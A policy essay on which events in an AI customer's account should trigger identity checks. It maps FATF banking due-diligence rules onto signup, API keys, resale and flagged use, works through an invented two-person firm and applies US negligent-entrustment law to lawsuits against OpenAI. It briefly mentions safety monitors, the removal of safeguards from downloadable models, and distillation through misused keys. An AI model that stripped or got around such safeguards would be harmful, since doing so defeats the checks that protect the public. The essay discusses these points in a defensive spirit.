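1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
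2. An internal team tests whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it acknowledges that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start".

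A company could decide that it needs customer identity checks as one of its internal controls against hacking or biological threats. An auditor under the third layer might then test whether the company carries out those checks, much as Swiss banks' audit firms did under the 1977 agreement. But the company would still have to choose what triggers a check, and two signatories could choose completely different triggers.

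## Which moments in an AI customer's life should require a check

An AI provider that has to choose its own triggers can go through the life of an account and look for the closest FATF rule at each point. Similar events can matter for different reasons, so the last column of the table also covers whether the reason for the financial rule holds for AI.

| Moment | Nearest FATF trigger or rule | Fit |
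|---|---|---|
| Signup | Establishing a business relationship | Close in form, but the reason is weak for ordinary models |
| New account after a ban | Establishing a business relationship | Close, if the provider can recognise the person |
| First payment | No trigger; the exemption for card purchases is nearest | Weak |
| First API key | Purpose of the relationship, with limits before verification | Fair |
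| Further API keys | People who act for a customer (Interpretive Note, paragraph 4) | Close if somebody new holds the key |
| Access upgrade | No trigger; delayed verification is nearest | Inexact, but the reason is strong |
| Sharp growth in use | Material change in how a customer uses an account (paragraph 10) | Fair |
| Resale | Accounts that banks hold for other banks (Recommendation 13) | Close |
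| Flagged use | Suspicion | Partial |
| Change of owner | Doubt about identity data | Close |
| Change of location | Doubt about identity data | Close only if the provider's rules depend on location |
| Change of payment method | Doubt about identity data | Weak on its own |

### Signup and people who return after a ban

A new chatbot account is much less useful to an abuser than a new bank account is to a launderer, who may get what he wants within minutes of opening it. As long as the chatbot account gives access only to ordinary models, the provider can refuse individual requests, and the user could find most of the answers elsewhere. A confirmed email address or phone number is therefore usually a sufficient check at sign-up.

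The best argument for asking more concerns people a provider has already removed. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for what a lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning", and OpenAI deactivated it. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. Eight months after the flag, she was the suspect in a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI did not spot the second account until police released her name, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada School Shooting Victims* (2026).

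An identity check on the second account would have exposed her only if OpenAI had also verified her name on the first. To catch people like this reliably, a provider would have to check everybody. With invented figures, a service that has 500 million users, bans 5,000 of them for planning violence and pays $1 per check would spend, for each banned user:

500,000,000 × $1 ÷ 5,000 = $100,000

The cost may be tolerable given the stakes, but nearly 500 million harmless people would also have to show an identity document. A much lighter measure is to compare each new signup with the phone numbers, payment cards and devices of banned accounts, and ask for identification only when something matches. A person who buys a new phone and card will get past this check.

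### The first payment and the first key

A provider can infer little from a first payment about what a customer will do. But the payment leaves a trail to the bank that issued the card, which is why the FATF's payment rule exempts card purchases. Stolen and prepaid cards weaken that trail, but asking for a passport at this point would mostly burden customers who have done nothing more than pay.

A customer's first API key lets software send thousands of requests without anyone typing them, and lets the customer build the model into a product for other people. The provider then has good reason to ask what the customer is building, as OpenAI asked GPT-3 developers in 2020. This question matches the third CDD measure, understanding the purpose of the business relationship. Even a false answer gives the provider something to compare with the customer's later use, which Monzo did not have.

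The provider can verify the answer later and restrict what the customer does until then, as paragraph 12 of the Interpretive Note requires of banks. It can do this by limiting the key's models, speed and spending from the start.

### Further keys

A company that creates a twelfth key for a new part of its software is still the same company with the same owners. If a provider treated every key as a new account, it would bring back the kind of repeated checks that FinCEN dropped in February 2026. Paragraph 4 of the Interpretive Note is a better model. It requires a bank to identify anyone who claims to act for a customer and to verify that person's identity and authority, but it does not require the bank to repeat its checks on the customer.

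A provider therefore mainly needs to know who will hold the key. A key stored on the company's own server gives no new person access. If the key goes to an employee, the administrator can confirm the employee's name. A freelancer's key might also need an expiry date and a spending cap. The comparison with banks is still loose, because a bank can check a face or signature against its records, while a key works for whoever has it.

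An AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, may start copies of itself and pass work to models from several companies, so an access key alone may not show who asked for what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin identification" for tying every AI action to a human principal, and they compare it with banks' customer checks. They propose a new kind of company that AIs would run and identifiable people would own. Each of the company's actions would have to carry its digital certificate, so that anyone could trace the action to the owners. They don't expect enough people to adopt this voluntarily. A provider could get part of the benefit now by requiring a named person to be responsible for each key's use.

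### Resale

Recommendation 13 covers cross-border relationships in which one bank holds an account for another. The bank holding the account must learn about the other bank's business and reputation, assess its controls against money laundering, get senior management's approval and settle each bank's responsibilities. It does not normally have to identify the other bank's customers. But if those customers can operate the account directly, it must satisfy itself that the other bank has carried out CDD on them and can supply the information on request.

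The same distinction works quite well for AI resellers. A homework app that sends the model a fixed set of instructions with each question gives its users little control over the model. A service that passes on whatever its users type gives them almost the same access as the provider's own customers have, so the provider should want to know whether anybody has identified those users.

The main difference is that the other bank has its own legal duty to check customers and a supervisor who can punish it, while an AI reseller usually has neither. The provider must create the duty by contract and then test whether the reseller fulfils it. This is expensive for thousands of small firms, so it makes sense to place heavy demands only on resellers that pass on open-ended access or strong models.

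### Growth in use and flagged use

Growth alone is a poor trigger, because the test under paragraph 10 is whether the change fits the customer's business. A shop's customer service bot may go from 2,000 to 40,000 conversations in the weeks before Christmas, which is consistent with running a shop. But if a dentist's appointment bot suddenly requests 40,000 worked answers to mathematics problems, somebody may be using the dentist's key for distillation. The provider should first ask the customer what happened, because proof of identity would not explain the change in use.

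Flagged use resembles the suspicion trigger, but the customer's identity may matter much less. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in San Francisco in April, alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's ChatGPT account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI upheld the decision on appeal, then reversed it after an employee reviewed the account. In November, the man's ex-girlfriend gave OpenAI his name and email address and said he was using ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

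If these allegations are true, OpenAI already knew who he was, and a photograph of his passport would have changed nothing. A competent person should review any flag about dangerous behaviour, and if the flag is correct, the company should reduce what the user can do. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), whose Google DeepMind paper took banks' checks as a template, suggest restricting access for users who often trigger safety monitors. Identification is useful when the reviewer can't decide without knowing who the user is, for example when an account may be a duplicate of a banned one.

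### Changes of owner, location and payment method

A change of owner fits the doubt trigger well because, as in banking, the name on file no longer belongs to the person in control. Approval to use a restricted AI model also makes a company more valuable, so someone who could not pass the checks might buy a company that already has. Providers will rarely learn of a sale unless they require customers to report it and periodically ask about ownership.

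A change of location matters if the provider does not serve some countries, or if another rule depends on where the customer is. A single login from abroad is weak evidence of a move, since people travel and use software that hides their location. Several months of use from an unsupported country would justify asking for proof of residence.

A new payment method by itself means very little, because cards expire and companies change banks. But a new card in a different name, followed an hour later by a new password and a login from another country, suggests that someone has taken over the account. The trigger that the new European regulation adds to the FATF's list fits this case best.

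### Where the comparison fails

Two of the five FATF triggers cover people without accounts. They rarely apply to AI because nearly all use runs through an account, except for chatbots that answer without a login. A provider that checks customers once they pass a certain number of requests is using a rule meant for people without accounts on its account holders. AI providers need such a rule only because, unlike banks, they ask for so little information at signup.

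A threshold also assumes that small amounts are mostly harmless. This is roughly true of laundering, where EUR 500 does less damage than EUR 5 million, and less true of terrorist financing. With AI it can fail completely. Providers measure use in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A 2,000-word answer that explained how to make a dangerous virus would take about:

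2,000 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2,700 tokens

If a provider checked customers who used more than 10 million tokens a month, this answer would be less than 0.03 per cent of the threshold. At $10 per million tokens, it would cost less than three cents, so it would not trigger a spending threshold either.

Some kinds of misuse, such as distillation, spam and large-scale fraud, require many answers from a model. A provider can reasonably use a volume threshold to trigger checks for these and a different trigger for knowledge that is dangerous in small quantities.

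An access upgrade is the obvious moment to require a check, though it has no exact counterpart on the FATF's list. A bank carries out all four CDD measures when it opens the account, and it usually asks extra questions at most when the customer adds a product later. The nearest rule is the delayed verification in paragraph 21, with the model's abilities in place of the transaction amount.

The reason for checking first carries over from banking to AI better here than anywhere else in the table. Once a customer has copied a working attack program, closing the account the next day does not get it back, just as closing an account does not get back laundered money that has left the bank. Shah and colleagues write of vetting uses as well as users, which banks do when they ask about purpose.

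When a provider replaces its standard model with a much stronger one, every existing customer gets an upgrade without asking for it, a complication that bank accounts lack. A check that applies only when a customer requests an upgrade would miss all of them. The provider should instead require the check when a customer first tries to use a dangerous ability, whichever model supplies it.

The last failure concerns what happens after a check. A bank deciding whether to report a customer has a legal test to apply and a financial intelligence unit to report to, which can combine reports from many banks. AI providers have no general equivalent of that unit, although American online services must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. Otherwise, each company decides whether to call the police and which police to call. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI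 In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement about the Tumbler Ridge suspect. OpenAI later told Canadian lawmakers that it would have referred her under its updated rules, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

This reduces the value of identification, since a verified name may never reach anyone who can act on it. But in the rare cases when a provider does call the police, having a name and a town may determine whether the police can act in time.

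### A two-person firm from signup to resale

In this invented example, Marta and Wim run a software firm in Ghent. Their first product looks for broken links and missing prices on small online shops' websites.

Marta opens a developer account on a Monday. The provider confirms her email address and phone number and compares them with those of banned accounts. Until these checks are done, she can only read the public documentation. Afterwards she can try ordinary models in her browser, with up to EUR 10 of free use. On Tuesday she adds a payment card, and the provider raises her limit to EUR 50 a month without asking for anything else.

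To create a key, she gives the firm's name, describes the product and names herself as the person responsible for the key. She can keep using the browser without giving these details. The provider doesn't verify them yet, so the key works only with ordinary models and has a spending limit of EUR 200 a month.

Marta then creates a second key for a test server, which needs no check, and a third for Wim, whose name and email address she confirms. When the firm hires a freelancer for a month, she creates a key that expires after 30 days and has a EUR 50 spending limit. The firm's existing keys work as usual throughout.

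In May a trade magazine recommends the product, and the firm's use rises from EUR 40 a month to the cap of EUR 200. The provider asks Marta what has changed. While it waits for her answer, it leaves the cap in place and blocks nothing below it. Marta answers that the firm has 60 new customers, and the requests are still about links and prices, so the provider raises the cap to EUR 1,000.

In September the firm also wants to test the shops' websites for security weaknesses, using a model that the provider reserves for vetted customers. This triggers the first full check. The provider finds the firm in the Belgian company register, confirms that Marta and Wim own half each, and verifies both their identities. It also asks how the firm makes sure that a shop's owner has agreed to the test. Until the firm passes, it keeps the access it had in August. If Wim has to wait three weeks for a new passport,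 the new feature is three weeks late, but existing customers are unaffected.

A month later, a classifier flags 30 of Wim's requests because he is attacking a practice website he built with deliberate faults. A reviewer compares the requests with the purpose on file, sees that the site belongs to the firm and closes the case without asking for his passport again. The firm keeps its access during the review. If Wim had been attacking the website of a real shop with no connection to the firm, the reviewer should have cut off the firm's access to the security model before asking questions.

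Then a web design agency wants to offer the product to its 300 clients. If the clients only press a button and receive a report, the provider needs to know that the agency exists, that each client has proved it controls the website, and that the firm will attach a separate code to each client's requests. If the clients could type their own instructions to the security model, the provider should either require somebody to identify each client or refuse the resale. Until the provider agrees, Marta and Wim can run the tests themselves and sell the agency finished reports.

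Under the scheme, the provider asks Marta and Wim for their passports only once, when they want something dangerous. The scheme is weaker before that point, because a firm that gave a false name in the first week could use ordinary models for months, spending up to EUR 1,000 a month. A provider that thinks its ordinary models can do serious harm would have to do the full check when it issues the first key.

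### Objections

People talk to chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, so a record that links a passport to a chat history may reveal more than a bank statement. The best way to limit this risk is to ask very few people for documents. If only upgrades require a document, someone can get advice about a divorce without showing one. The provider can also have another company check the document, so that the provider keeps only the result.

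However, a provider cannot promise its customers complete anonymity and also make its bans permanent. If it keeps only the result of a check, it will not recognise the same passport next time, which makes bans harder to enforce. It could instead store a code derived from the document number, but the code would stop matching once the person renewed the passport, and it would still be a lasting identifier that the police could ask for.

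People without identity documents could object that checks would shut them out, as banks' checks have done to many of them. FATF's *Public Consultation on AML/CFT and Financial Inclusion* (2024) presented its proposals for more proportionate and simplified checks as part of work on the unintended consequences of its own rules. AI providers can leave ordinary models open to people without documents. For upgrades, a university or employer that the provider has already verified could vouch for someone. An independent researcher with no passport and no employer would still be unable to upgrade.

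Wrongly flagged users will always be numerous, even with a good classifier, because so few people are planning anything harmful. Take a million users, of whom 100 have harmful plans, and a classifier that catches 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About eleven in every twelve flagged users have done nothing wrong. A provider can't eliminate false flags, but it can keep the burden on these users small by having a person review each flag before requesting a passport, leaving ordinary access on in the meantime, and allowing an appeal. Human reviewers also make mistakes. If the *Doe* complaint is accurate, an employee wrongly restored the account of a man the automated system had correctly flagged.

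Freely downloadable models probably raise the hardest objection to these checks. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately, with no provider to ask for identification, and can often remove its safeguards. Checking customers of a hosted model achieves little if a downloadable one works as well for the same task. But a check can still limit access to whatever the strongest hosted models do better, and many would-be abusers lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves. Banks' checks are similarly useful even though criminals can carry cash. By this reasoning, providers should drop a check once downloadable models catch up, because it would then inconvenience honest customers for almost no benefit.

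### What a supplier knew: the law of negligence

No FATF rule obliges an AI provider to adopt any of these triggers, but victims can sue for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. A defendant who owed the victim that care may have to pay for the resulting harm. In the United States, state courts make most negligence law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises that law in its Restatements, which courts often adopt but don't have to.

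Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers what lawyers call negligent entrustment. It applies to someone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable piece of property, for another person to use. The supplier is liable if:

- the supplier "knows or has reason to know" that the person is likely, through youth, inexperience or some other cause, to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm; and
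- physical harm results, either to the user or to others whom the supplier should expect its use to endanger.

The usual example is lending a car to a drunk. *Vince v. Wilson*, a Vermont case, quotes a Restatement comment that extends the rule to sellers, lessors and donors as well as lenders. *Negligent Commercial Transactions* (1988), a law review note, lists suits against companies that sold or leased goods such as construction cranes, tar kettles, railway engines and petrol. The supplier's knowledge of past conduct can matter a good deal. According to the court's summary in *Martell v Driscoll et al*, an incompetent driver in Kansas can be one with "known habits of recklessness".

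*Elements Defined*, a chapter on Colorado law, contrasts "reason to know" with the broader "should know", the test in ordinary negligence. "Should know" requires a supplier to make reasonable efforts to find something out, whereas "reason to know" only requires it to draw the sensible conclusion from information it already has. A car dealer may therefore be liable if it knows that a buyer drives badly, but may not be if it doesn't know. In the Michigan Court of Appeals case *Buschlen v Ford Motor Co* (1982), the claim failed because the plaintiffs had not shown that Ford had special notice of anything unsafe about the company it had entrusted with a die.

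So section 390 gives a provider little reason to check everyone at signup, when it knows nothing against them. The suspicion and doubt triggers are much closer to section 390, because both start from information the business already has. A reviewer's conclusion that a user is planning an attack is plainly relevant to what the provider knew. Doubt about a user's identity is usually weaker evidence, because a false name doesn't show that the user will hurt anyone. It becomes strong evidence if the doubt is about whether a new customer is the person the provider banned last month for planning violence.

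The choice of test may matter a great deal for the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case. If OpenAI's systems held information that linked the two accounts, a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI had reason to know who was using the second. If they held no such information, the plaintiff would have to argue that OpenAI should have looked for a link. Section 390 doesn't require that search, but ordinary negligence might. An automatic flag that no employee has read doesn't fit clearly into either case.

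A rule based only on existing knowledge lets a provider reduce its risk by monitoring less. The neighbouring section 308 partly addresses this because its test is "knows or should know". It covers letting someone use a thing, or engage in an activity, that is under the defendant's control. An article by the Colorado Bar Association notes that the Restatement treats section 390 as a special application of section 308. Section 308 looks like the better fit for an AI provider, which runs the model itself and can stop the next request, whereas a car dealer loses control of the car at the sale. It may also avoid an argument about whether access to a model on somebody else's computer counts as a chattel.

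The first claim in the *Doe* complaint is negligent entrustment. The complaint stresses that OpenAI could suspend or restore accounts, and uses the wider phrase "knew or should have known". The ex-girlfriend's letter may be better evidence than the automated flag because it named the user and described what he was doing. In that respect it is much like the special notice that was missing in *Buschlen*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's reply that it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments, working with mental health clinicians.

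The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) is sceptical about most of the claims. The harm appears to be emotional distress without physical injury, and negligence law allows damages for that only in a narrow range of cases. American courts have also generally held that the First Amendment bars negligence claims over the content of speech, such as films and songs. Both points are serious, but a claim about restoring a dangerous person's account depends less on what ChatGPT wrote than a claim about ChatGPT's design.

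Lawsuits over shootings do involve physical harm. In a suit over the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, replies that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. British Columbia's suit, filed on 21 September 2026, relies on a duty to warn the police, which no court had yet applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The law also varies by state. Another treatise chapter, *Elements Defined*, describes a South Carolina court that refused to adopt either section 308 or section 390.

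A plaintiff might cite Recommendation 10 to argue that a careful AI provider would check its customers when a bank would. This is weak evidence at best, because courts deciding what counts as reasonable care look at what the defendant's own industry normally does. Even that custom is not decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeal court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the trade did without them.

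The banking rule also has a different purpose, which is to make dirty money traceable. It was not written to protect people such as a stalker's victim or a pupil at a school. American courts have generally refused to let even fraud victims sue a bank merely for breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, so someone harmed through an AI model can hardly expect more from that law.

The financial rule might help a plaintiff a little by showing that large businesses can check identities at reasonable cost. The practice of other AI providers would be more persuasive. If several of them verify customers before giving them access to a hacking model, a competitor that gives the same access to anyone with an email address will have to explain why.
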